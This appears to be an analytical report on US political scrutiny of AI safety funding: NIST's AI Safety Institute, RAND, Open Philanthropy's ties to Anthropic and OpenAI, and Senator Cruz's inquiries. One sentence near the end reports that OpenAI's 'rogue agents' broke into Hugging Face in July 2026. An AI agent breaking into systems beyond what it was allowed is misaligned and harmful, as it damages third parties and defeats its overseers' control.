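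Suppose, for example, that a correct answer has ten parts, a model is equally likely to get each part right, and the researcher gives credit only if all ten are right. If the chance for each part is 50 per cent, the model will produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent it will succeed about 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent about 60 per cent of the time. The model's skill improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, much of the apparent jump became smooth and predictable growth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods.

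The critics did not settle whether sudden jumps in performance matter in practice. Someone who needs a complete answer gets no benefit from one that is 80 per cent right, so a sudden rise in perfect answers can matter even if the underlying skill grew gradually.

The dispute is good evidence for the lawmakers' point that a method of evaluation can mislead, which is an excellent reason for NIST to work on measurement. It is poor evidence that AI safety researchers escape expert criticism, since outside experts used public test results to challenge a prominent claim and published their objection within about a year. The claim also did not come from the kind of group the six lawmakers seemed to have in mind. Wei and most of his colleagues worked at Google, and their paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

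Evidence from outside the letter better supports its complaint about definitions. In March 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president, convened two expert panels on AI safety and its methods. Its findings began with what the term encompasses, which suggests that the meaning was not settled. *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), by the research institute Data & Society, cited the letter in arguing that methods in AI safety "are contested and lack scientific validity". The institute wanted NIST to build agreement on methods that protect people's rights. Critics who thought that officials were neglecting AI's present harms could thus use the letter, although it had not taken their side on that question.

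### Who said that RAND was a recipient

Politico reported that RAND was one of the groups NIST planned to fund, citing two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. Vaughan would not confirm or deny this, or identify the second group. Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership.

The footnote gives the two sources some support, since the signatories could have made their point with many other reports. But RAND's report was recent, had attracted wide attention, and covered exactly the kind of risk the institute would study, so the lawmakers could easily have cited it without having RAND's funding in mind. The claim that RAND was a candidate is plausible but unconfirmed.

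The same two people are the only source for the claim that the committee was worried about RAND's link to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk. If they are right, the six signers left their main objection out of the letter. They may have done so deliberately, because a complaint about scientific standards was easier for both parties to sign and did not require proof that a donor had influenced anyone. The sources may instead have attributed their own opinion to the committee. The policy professional asked how RAND could "take Open [Philanthropy] money" and then get government money for the same work. That person's employer may also have had an interest in who would write the government's tests.

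Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, spoke to Politico on the record. She thought the letter showed that Congress was noticing "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language", and that whoever decides what to measure also decides what AI governance is about. This objection is stronger than the one about money. It would apply to a grant to RAND even if Open Philanthropy had never funded RAND, and a competition would not fully answer it, because NIST would still have to choose the criteria.

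### The awards that followed

No NIST award to RAND for AI safety research has come to light since the letter, and public accounts still do not identify the second group. NIST may have dropped the plan because of the criticism, because it had too little money, or because it had never firmly decided. Its promise to explore a competition suggests that the letter had some effect, but NIST had not publicly stated its plans beforehand, so it is unclear whether the promise was a change.

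The clearest later example of how NIST pays for outside work on AI evaluation is a $6 million grant to Carnegie Mellon University to set up a joint centre for testing modern AI systems. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the grant in September 2024, and NIST awarded it through its existing Measurement Science and Engineering Research Grant Program. HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, a public record of the grant, gives its number and three goals, which are to improve the management of AI risks, check evaluation methods with outside partners and put the results into practice.

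This award was much closer to what the lawmakers had wanted than an unannounced one would have been. The recipient was a university with a long record in computer science, and the award's purpose and amount are public. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the centre supports NIST's AI Innovation Lab rather than the AI Safety Institute, and NIST did not say in its announcement whether other universities competed for the money.

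NIST made a larger award under Trump. King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the agency announced $20 million for two AI centres with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, one for manufacturing and one for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. MITRE, like RAND, runs federally funded research centres. NIST therefore still relied on large, established contractors, but it now announced the partner and the sum.

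### What became of the institute

In February 2024, three of the six signatories asked the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million for the institute. Stevens and Obernolte led the letter and Lofgren signed it, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). NIST would spend the money on experts in red-teaming and evaluation, the consortium, and a joint research centre for AI safety. The three evidently did not think the weaknesses they had described in December were a reason to deny the institute funding. Their request was a sensible remedy for the first complaint, because an agency that can afford its own experts has less need to outsource the work.

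Four senators had made the same request in January. They were Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Heinrich, Rounds and Young, whose offices had all hosted Horizon fellows.

The institute was still short of money in May 2024, when Locascio told the House Science Committee that NIST was spending $6 million on it and that continuing its work without more would be "very, very tough," according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*. The institute eventually got about what the lawmakers had asked for. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives its funding as $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The two figures are compatible if NIST had not yet spent or received the full amount when Locascio testified.

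The institute also gained a link to Open Philanthropy that did not depend on a grant to RAND. In April 2024 the Commerce Department added five people to the institute's leadership, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. The government could supervise him as an employee in a way it could not supervise an outside grantee. In August the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing.

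The institute survived Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025, which is further evidence that it had never legally depended on the order. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February, and Fortune (2025) covered reported firings and noted that neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, accused the administration of "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe". In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the standards had been voluntary.

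The director's post then stayed empty for more than a year, according to Roko's Basilisk's newsletter *The Office With No Veto*. Chris Fall became director in spring 2026 and resigned on 20 July, after about three months, without a public explanation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily. The newsletter also reports that the centre had to stop publishing its evaluations after Trump's order of June 2026. If that is right, nobody can now check the government's own results, even though the six had warned NIST in their letter about outside researchers who hid behind secrecy.

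Obernolte has since tried to give the centre the legal basis it lacked in 2023. The American Institute of Physics had earlier reported his plan to put it into law, and the House Science Committee approved his bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reported that the vote was unanimous and that the bill would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million and proposed that figure in an amendment, but he withdrew the amendment because he could not yet tell how much was necessary. Lofgren said she would have supported it.

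At a hearing the following month, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more resources. He said people with the skills to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to recruit them for limited "tours of duty" in government.

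## Senator Cruz's inquiries into borrowed staff and RAND

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote alone in 2024 and asked for far more than the six House members from both parties, who asked NIST only for a briefing. He was then the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Senate Commerce Committee. A ranking member can request records from agencies and private organisations but cannot force anyone to hand them over. Cruz wrote to four agencies in July about staff on outside payrolls, to RAND in September about Executive Order 14110, and to the Justice Department in November about a British research group.

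### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

The July letters drew on an older dispute that did not involve Open Philanthropy. In March 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was indirectly paying staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Winters (2022) recounted the main findings in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly covered the salary of Marc Aidinoff, who became the office's chief of staff. The office's lawyers had urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

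The Washington Times (2022) explained that Schmidt Futures, as a limited liability company, could not legally fund federal posts. But it could give money to a nonprofit, the Federation of American Scientists, which could pay people on IPA assignments. These assignments let an outside institution's employee fill a federal post temporarily.

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the matter in January 2023. In his letter to the science office, Grassley (2023) cited Politico's later finding that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden officials through the federation. He also cited an internal email from August 2021 in which a White House official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. Schmidt Futures was only one of more than 20 backers of the federation's fellowship project, and the money went through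 an independent charity, but the email suggests that officials knew whose money they were getting.

Grassley objected to Schmidt's investments in AI companies, including the defence contractor Rebellion Defense. Federal guidance requires an IPA assignment to serve a "sound public purpose", and Grassley wrote that this does not include serving corporations or their shareholders. Schmidt's investments posed a more conventional conflict of interest than the one critics saw in the Horizon fellowships, because federal decisions could raise or lower the value of his holdings.

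Cruz used Schmidt as his first example in July 2024, but the example does not fit his argument well. He complained that Schmidt had placed associates in the science office, which he said had an "aggressive agenda" on algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by automated systems). Winters had criticised Schmidt for the opposite reason: Schmidt had chaired a national commission on AI that pressed for more research spending and, in Winters' view, recommended little to protect individuals. A group Schmidt formed afterwards published a blog post that dismissed protective regulation as "virtue signaling". If Schmidt's money affected the science office's work on discrimination, it more likely weakened that work.

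### The July letters

On 1 July 2024 Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. Axios' *Scoop* first reported the letters. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the one to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and Cruz makes the same argument in the others in nearly the same words.

Cruz thought the government had hired too few people to do the work the order required. The order gave agencies more than 100 tasks, and in April 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished everything due within 180 days and had hired 150 people for AI roles. Cruz acknowledged that agencies could have paused other projects or given current employees extra duties. But he suggested that the explanation "may be" IPA assignments, and that the borrowed staff might be shaping policy to benefit whoever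 funded their employers.

The low number of recruits is weak evidence for this, because agencies already employed lawyers, analysts and scientists who write reports and guidance for every president, and more than 50 federal entities shared the order's tasks. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, also overstated the problem. It claimed that agencies had completed "all required actions", but Cruz's letters mentioned only those due within 180 days.

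The theory fits the FTC least well. In a footnote to his letter to FTC chair Lina Khan, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz conceded that the order set no deadlines for independent agencies like the FTC. If the FTC had borrowed staff for AI work, the rush to meet Biden's deadlines could not have been the reason.

Cruz's questions were better than his theory, because they would have tested the other explanations too. He asked each agency for:

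- a list of everyone working there under the IPA programme or similar arrangements, with their titles, offices and AI work, and a copy of each written agreement;
- the number of people hired since October 2023 to work on AI, and the share of their time they spent on it;
- the number of existing employees who had taken on AI work in addition to their other duties;
- the number of employees who had moved to AI work full time.

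Cruz also had a good reason to ask, because all four agencies wanted more money or staff for 2025 and none had told Congress how many people it already had working on AI.

| Agency | Request to Congress for 2025, as Cruz described it |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 39 AI posts, of which 33 were at NIST |
| Federal Trade Commission | 10 posts on emerging technology, such as AI, in advertising and marketing |
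| National Science Foundation | $66 million more for AI work, 90 more posts of all kinds, and funding to help support 1,630 IPA positions |
| Transportation Department | 9 posts, of which 4 were in the chief information officer's office and 5 in a research agency for infrastructure |

The last line comes from the letter to Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted with the others. The National Science Foundation's line is the most revealing. Its figure of 1,630, from the letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), seems very high for an agency of that size and may include ordinary staff. But Cruz wrote that the agency wanted federal money for these positions, which conflicts with his argument in the same letter that IPA assignments attract agencies because they provide talent "at no cost".

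Although Cruz was worried about funders, his letters also left out the most useful question, which was who ultimately paid each borrowed employee. The written agreements would have named the home institution and shown how the parties divided the salary, but they would not necessarily have named the institution's donors. An agreement with Georgetown, for example, might not have mentioned Open Philanthropy. Grassley had come closer to asking this when he told the science office to identify staff whose salaries came from the federation and to hand over its communications with Schmidt Futures.

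There was no central register that could have answered Cruz's first question. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had already examined the programme and found it unclear how many agencies were using IPA assignments to fill skills gaps. It recommended that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, collect complete and accurate data. A central register would have been more useful than four separate replies because it would have covered the whole government and continued after one senator's inquiry.

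Cruz set a deadline of 15 July 2024. His staff had already contacted the four agencies without getting a response. Federal News Network reported that Grassley had also asked ten agencies about IPA staff in January 2023, and a letter from Grassley (2023) to Khan shows that the FTC was one of them. Cruz cited no answer to that earlier request, which suggests that it had produced little. None of the four agencies seems to have published a reply to Cruz. When the Washington Examiner covered his letters again in April 2026, it quoted his accusations but reported no resulting documents or findings. His office did not respond to the newspaper.

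### Did Moskovitz pay fellows at three agencies?

Cruz's most specific allegation was that Dustin Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department through the IPA programme. The Senate Commerce Committee copy of the letter cites only a New York Post article of 8 March 2024 for this.

The list of agencies is probably right, since the Washington Examiner later named the White House, Defense and Commerce among the places where Horizon had put fellows. Andrew Lohn of CSET also served as director for emerging technology on the National Security Council staff under a personnel agreement with the centre, according to Lohn's CSET staff biography.

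Whether Moskovitz "paid" these people depends on which route they took. Horizon pays its fellows from donations, and Moskovitz and his wife were major donors, so it is fair to say that he helped pay Horizon fellows in federal agencies, although Horizon had other donors and issued the pay itself. CSET's staff differ because the government may have reimbursed Georgetown for them, as it did for Ben Buchanan, the only CSET case with public paperwork.

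Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from the inside. That does not follow even if Moskovitz funded every salary Cruz mentioned, because Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was giving as a philanthropist. Whether his foundation amounted to an arm of AI companies is a separate question. The science fellowships backed by Google and Microsoft fit Cruz's conclusion better, but he did not mention them, possibly because those fellows worked in Congress and his letters concerned the executive branch.

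Cruz also mentioned two officials he considered too close to the dominant companies. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the AI Safety Institute, had once run a team at OpenAI. Tantum Collins, on the National Security Council staff, had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Cruz did not claim that either man was on an IPA assignment or still being paid by a former employer. Their careers might justify stricter rules on people moving between companies and government, but a list of borrowed staff would not have included them.

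### The Buchanan records

The Washington Examiner's 2026 article provides the kind of evidence Cruz had asked the agencies for. It describes how Jason Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House from CSET. According to a CSET news item, Matheny had arrived as a deputy assistant to the president, a deputy director of the same science office that had taken Schmidt's fellows, and a coordinator for technology at the National Security Council.

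Georgetown paid Buchanan and the government reimbursed the university, so the foundation did not pay for his work in the White House. If the foundation's grants to CSET had been covering his salary before, the reimbursement presumably freed that money for other work at the centre. That would have been a small benefit to the foundation's programme, but it gave the foundation no control over him.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with the ethics rules and taken leave from his Georgetown professorship, and that Congress had passed the Act precisely to bring "technical academics into government". He described his career as an effort to ensure that the United States, not China, led the world in AI.

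Buchanan's point about the Act is sound, because lending university experts to agencies is one of its ordinary uses. His professorship also bears on whether he depended on the foundation. An employee on loan may worry about displeasing whoever funds the job he will return to, but a professor at a large university has less reason to worry than someone whose job depends entirely on one donor. Buchanan held both kinds of job, and how Georgetown funded his professorship is not public.

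Matheny's choice of Buchanan tied the White House to CSET. Matheny filled an AI policy post from a centre that he had run until recently on one foundation's money. New officials do often recruit people they have worked with, and senior White House jobs rarely go through open competition. Cruz's questions about salaries would not have revealed the link to CSET, because the government paid for everything.

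### Buchanan and the chip export rules

The Examiner connected Buchanan's appointment to chip exports. It pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, that Buchanan later helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and that Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 asking it to keep export controls. The article then states that the administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". A reader would assume this was the rule Buchanan had helped design.

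The article conflates two rules. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Buchanan helped design this policy. In January 2025, during Biden's last days in office, the department issued a much broader rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the broader rule. The 2022 controls on China did not depend on that rule and stayed in place.

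The Examiner's argument is weaker when the 2022 controls and the 2025 rule are considered separately. Buchanan's role in the 2022 controls is well documented, but the newspaper gives no sign that Anthropic was asking for them then. The company was less than two years old, and it sent its letter to Trump more than two years after the controls. On the 2025 rule, Anthropic clearly wanted to keep export controls, but the newspaper gives no evidence about what Buchanan did. He may well have worked on it.

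A remark by Matheny is better evidence of RAND's influence on chip policy than the case against Buchanan, which relies on where he used to work, because Matheny was describing that influence directly. At the internal meeting in October 2023 where he spoke about the executive order, he claimed that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", the Washington Examiner reported in 2025. The Commerce Department had tightened the 2022 controls that month. However, "informed" may mean only that officials had read the work, and Matheny was speaking to his own employees, who would have liked to hear that it mattered.

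Cruz did not ask RAND about export controls. Many Republicans favoured the controls, so investigating who had shaped them would have been less useful to him politically than investigating Biden's order.

### The letter to RAND

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 and asked for answers within two weeks. His account of RAND's role in drafting the order came largely from Politico, and he overstated how closely the order followed Jeff Alstott's testimony. His questions were meant to get beyond the press reports. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) summarises all five:

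- what RAND did in drafting the order;
- which RAND employees, contractors and consultants had certain links to the government or to outside funders;
- which federal grants and contracts RAND had received since January 2021 on AI or on false and misleading information;
- which federal employees RAND had met between 1 June and 1 November 2023;
- every document and piece of research that RAND had given the government since January 2021.

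In the second question of his letter, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz asked RAND to name anyone who had advised the government on the order before its publication, anyone it had hired from the government since, and anyone another organisation had paid to work at RAND. This last group would have included the Horizon fellows whom RAND hosted. RAND could have answered in a few pages, and the names would have settled much of the dispute over who wrote which parts of the order.

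The other requests were less well designed. The one about meetings covered only those from 1 June onward, but Alstott had already circulated his licensing proposal in Congress by April. If he or his colleagues had also shown it to the White House in the spring, a complete answer would not have included that. The final request was far too broad. RAND works mostly for the government, so Cruz was asking for several years of its output, much of it probably classified or confidential, which gave RAND an easy reason to refuse.

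Cruz added that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute. The Washington Examiner reported that he had once been on its advisory board, which is a looser connection, since advisers do not normally govern an organisation.

RAND does not seem to have published an answer. The closest is its 2025 statement to Fox News, in which it responded in general terms to Cruz's first question but did not name anyone who worked on the order or mention any meeting. RAND had no legal duty to reply, but it cites its openness as a safeguard and could have published a list of the staff who worked on the order.

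### The charge that RAND had aided censorship

Cruz called RAND's work on the order "unsurprising" because RAND had ties to AI companies and, he claimed, had already helped the administration censor Americans online. To support the censorship claim, he cited two government contracts and two RAND publications.

Both contracts came from the Department of Homeland Security and concerned what officials called MDM, short for misinformation (false), disinformation (deliberately false) and malinformation (true but used to mislead or harm). In September 2021 the department hired RAND to study which of its agencies' missions were vulnerable to MDM. In June 2022 it gave RAND a contract, without competition, to develop a research agenda supporting its work against MDM.

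As Cruz described them, neither contract involved removing or restricting anyone's speech. The 2021 study was about the department's own weaknesses, perhaps including how false rumours might disrupt disaster relief. The 2022 contract comes closer to the charge because its purpose was to support "counter-MDM programming", which could include efforts to have posts removed, but it was for a research agenda, which is a list of questions to study. Cruz cited only the public contract summaries and none of the work RAND delivered. He noted in a footnote that the administration had frozen millions of dollars for such research contracts in summer 2022, after an outcry over a planned Disinformation Governance Board. He did not say whether the freeze had stopped RAND's June contract, so RAND may never have finished the work.

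The first publication was a May 2023 report by Timothy Marler, Zara Fatima Abdurahaman and colleagues on virtual worlds and homeland security. Cruz accused them of calling on the government "to spy within the metaverse", but "spy" was his word. The ten words he quoted from the report refer to tracking the spread of false and misleading information and to the difficulty of doing so. Monitoring speech in virtual worlds could threaten privacy and might discourage some people from speaking, but it is not the same as deleting their posts. Cruz did not claim that the government had acted on the idea.

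The second publication, from April 2024, supports him better. Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra discussed how AI that generates text and images might spread false information. They suggested that the government consider setting "requirements for basic content moderation regimes", for instance by regulating training data or requiring filters on what users enter and what models produce, and raised the possibility of making developers liable for what their models generate. Someone who believes that the government should stay out of decisions about permissible speech has good reason to object to these ideas. But Helmus and Chandra proposed them openly, to Congress among others, and six months after Biden had signed the order, so the paper cannot show that RAND helped with censorship "before drafting" it, as Cruz alleged. Cruz also quoted their warning that a new president could overturn the order,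 which Trump did nine months later.

Cruz tried to connect RAND with actual removals by writing that watchdog groups were concerned that "awards like these" had led to the censorship of conservatives and Christians. He cited a news story about the Media Research Center, a conservative group, but did not name a post, account or platform affected by RAND's work. The broader dispute over whether Biden's officials had coerced social media companies was serious and had reached the Supreme Court that year in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Cruz took his description of a "widespread censorship campaign" from a dissent in that case; the majority had held that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Evidence that officials pressured companies would not show that RAND took part.

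The evidence supports the narrower claim that the government paid RAND to study false information and that some RAND researchers favoured rules on how AI companies moderate content, but not the charge of censorship. The charge also would not explain RAND's interest in the section of the order that Politico linked to RAND, because that section dealt mainly with computing power, weapons and cyberattacks.

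### The Centre for the Governance of AI

On 21 November 2024, after Trump won the election, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which he suspected of breaking the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Act allows people to do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or company, but requires them to register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities and payments.

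Cruz had a plausible case that GovAI's activities were political in the Act's broad sense, which covers attempts to influence federal policy. In the letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he noted that GovAI had commented on federal AI policies, spoken at the Senate's AI Insight Forum and lobbied officials in Washington. NIST had cited its work in draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, and GovAI had joined the AI Safety Institute's consortium. In the week of the letter, it was also hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's own AI Safety Institute. The Act exempts scholarly work, but Cruz anticipated the defence that GovAI was an academic body and cited a 2023 Justice Department opinion that an organisation loses the exemption if it undertakes any political activity.

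The foreign principal is hard to identify. Cruz wrote that GovAI itself "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'", because it was organised in Britain, had mostly foreign directors and ran its American branch from a virtual office. On that reading, those acting for GovAI in the United States would have to register, yet he concluded that "the Centre" should. If he meant that GovAI was acting for the British government, he needed evidence that the government directed or financed it. He offered joint research and a shared conference, neither of which amounts to control.

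Cruz never mentioned who funded GovAI. Open Philanthropy had funded it, and he had named the foundation in his letter to RAND only ten weeks earlier. Mentioning the funding would have linked GovAI to his other inquiries, but it would have made the foreign-agent case harder to make. An organisation can fall under the Act because a foreign principal pays for a major part of its activities, and money from a San Francisco foundation does not count towards that. The funding would not have cleared GovAI, since foreign direction can be enough without foreign money, but it would have drawn attention to how little evidence Cruz had given of either.

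He also wrongly described GovAI as focused on "left-wing social policy", citing references to unemployment and inequality on its website. GovAI had advised the White House on training runs, cybersecurity and possible licences for advanced models. This advice was close to the compute reporting provisions Cruz wanted to abolish, so he had overlooked the best evidence that GovAI might have influenced the order.

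Cruz asserted in his letter that GovAI was "not complying with U.S. law", but the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, stated only that the group "does not appear" to have registered. In FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, a GovAI spokesperson said the group was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately comment. Cruz had asked the department for GovAI's registration records and correspondence by 12 December, about five weeks before the administration left office. No reply or finding seems to have become public.

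### After Cruz became chairman

In July 2024 Axios suggested that the letters to the agencies could begin a lengthy investigation if Republicans retook the Senate. They did, and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee in January 2025. His party now controlled the agencies that held the staffing records, so he should have been able to get them more easily. But Trump revoked Biden's order that month, which removed much of the practical reason to find out who had carried it out.

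Cruz kept pursuing the themes of the letters with other targets. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* announced an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum. He accused the group of using federal grants to promote state AI laws, whereas the letters had concerned private money paying for public officials. In October 2025 he released a report on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and government pressure on social media companies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* (2025). One of the first Horizon fellows had worked at the agency, which is part of Homeland Security.

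## The charges of self-interest and of a narrowed debate

In his July 2024 letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz accused large AI companies of "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda" through borrowed staff. Since Politico's first report, critics had suspected that Open Philanthropy wanted rules that would profit the AI companies it was close to. Some also worried that its money drew officials' attention towards future catastrophes and away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination by automated systems. Either complaint could be true without the other, since a donor can narrow a debate without profiting from it.

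### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, to be paid over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the foundation got no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on the board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) gives the partnership with OpenAI, more than the work the money would fund, as the main reason for the grant. The foundation expected to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and to be better placed to promote its own priorities within AI.

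The foundation also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, where Daniela Amodei became president. Karnofsky married her, and Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had hired him.

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. Until December 2023, Jason Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors.

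| Tie | Company | Period | Current in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million grant | OpenAI | 2017, over three years | No |
| Karnofsky's board seat | OpenAI | 2017 to 2021 | No |
| Moskovitz's investment | Anthropic | From early 2021; moved to his charity in 2025 | Yes |
| Muehlhauser's board seat | Anthropic | Until May 2024 | Yes |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei | Anthropic | Engaged by March 2017 | Yes |
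| Matheny's trusteeship | Anthropic | Until December 2023 | Yes |

Lazzaro described the foundation as tied to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its formal ties to OpenAI had ended by then. Its ties to Anthropic were current. According to Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser, a director of Anthropic, recommended the October 2023 gift of $10.5 million to RAND. Matheny, a trustee of Anthropic, decided how to spend it. That same month, Biden signed an order imposing duties on companies like Anthropic.

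Federal conflict-of-interest law treats an organisation's finances as the personal finances of any official who is its director or trustee, and normally bars the official from decisions that would affect them. Neither man was an official, so the law did not apply. But the government was relying on RAND's advice, and the same reasoning suggests that Matheny should have stayed out of work on the order while he was a trustee. RAND's statement that he had no role in crafting it therefore matters more than it first appears to. The trustees were not supposed to have any financial stake in Anthropic, which reduces the concern about Matheny but not the concern about Muehlhauser's seat.

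Outsiders would have had trouble noticing the overlap from the foundation's records. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing relationships in its public grant write-ups and removed most of the earlier disclosures. It continued to handle conflicts internally. Some effective altruists thought this was too lax, and one complained that the foundation did not require staff with conflicts to withdraw from decisions on the affected grants.

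Cruz missed most of these connections. He named Christiano in his letter because Christiano had once run a team at OpenAI, but Christiano was more closely connected to Open Philanthropy, which he had advised while living with its executive director.

The foundation's critics have also asked whether it helped build the industry it now wants the government to watch. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion among effective altruists, one participant who had reviewed messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, and thought it would probably have raised its next round of money before 2019. Another participant asked whether, without the $30 million, OpenAI would have achieved enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. Nobody can settle that now, but the grant was large enough to make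 it a fair question.

### Whose money it was

In his letter, Cruz treated Moskovitz's money as the AI companies' own, as if the foundation were their charitable arm. The record does not support this. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owned or controlled the foundation, and the one large payment between the foundation and an AI developer went from the foundation to OpenAI. Cruz could accurately have said that the foundation's main donor held shares in one AI company and that several people close to the foundation helped govern that company.

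Moskovitz had pledged to put any returns on those shares into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the whole stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. The transfer was a better safeguard than the pledge because he no longer controlled the timing of the gift.

The interest remains in part, because the charity will have more to give if Anthropic prospers. $500 million is about an eighth of the $4 billion that the foundation said it had given with Moskovitz and Tuna by November 2025. Moskovitz cannot spend the money on himself, but his charity can spend it on causes he favours, including AI policy.

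This institutional interest will probably grow. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor reported in 2026 that Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient Giving, and expected it to become one of the two main channels for the money that staff and investors would give away after Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Coefficient Giving is already the largest funder among the organisations that could receive Anthropic employees' money.

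If that happens, people whose wealth depends on AI companies will supply much of the money for groups that scrutinise those companies. The problem has already appeared on a small scale. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, to help investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* noted that the next wave of such funding depends on the share listings. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". Cruz's description of the foundation was wrong in 2024 but could become more accurate as the foundation's donors change.

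### Who gains from reporting and from licensing

A tie to Anthropic matters more if the foundation's preferred policies would help Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that licensing would entrench the largest firms, because few others could afford to comply. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, replied that rules on the largest models would burden the richest companies. Levine and the critics were partly discussing different policies, so it helps to consider reporting requirements separately from licensing.

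Cruz applied Raji's argument to the reporting rules in Biden's order, writing that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies" by imposing "burdensome reporting requirements". Fortune (2024) described venture capitalists, heads of mid-sized software companies and supporters of open-source AI who also thought the biggest developers wanted to use rules like Biden's order to lock in their lead. Fortune overstated the order by describing it as a plan for testing and "approval guidelines", since it did not require developers to get approval.

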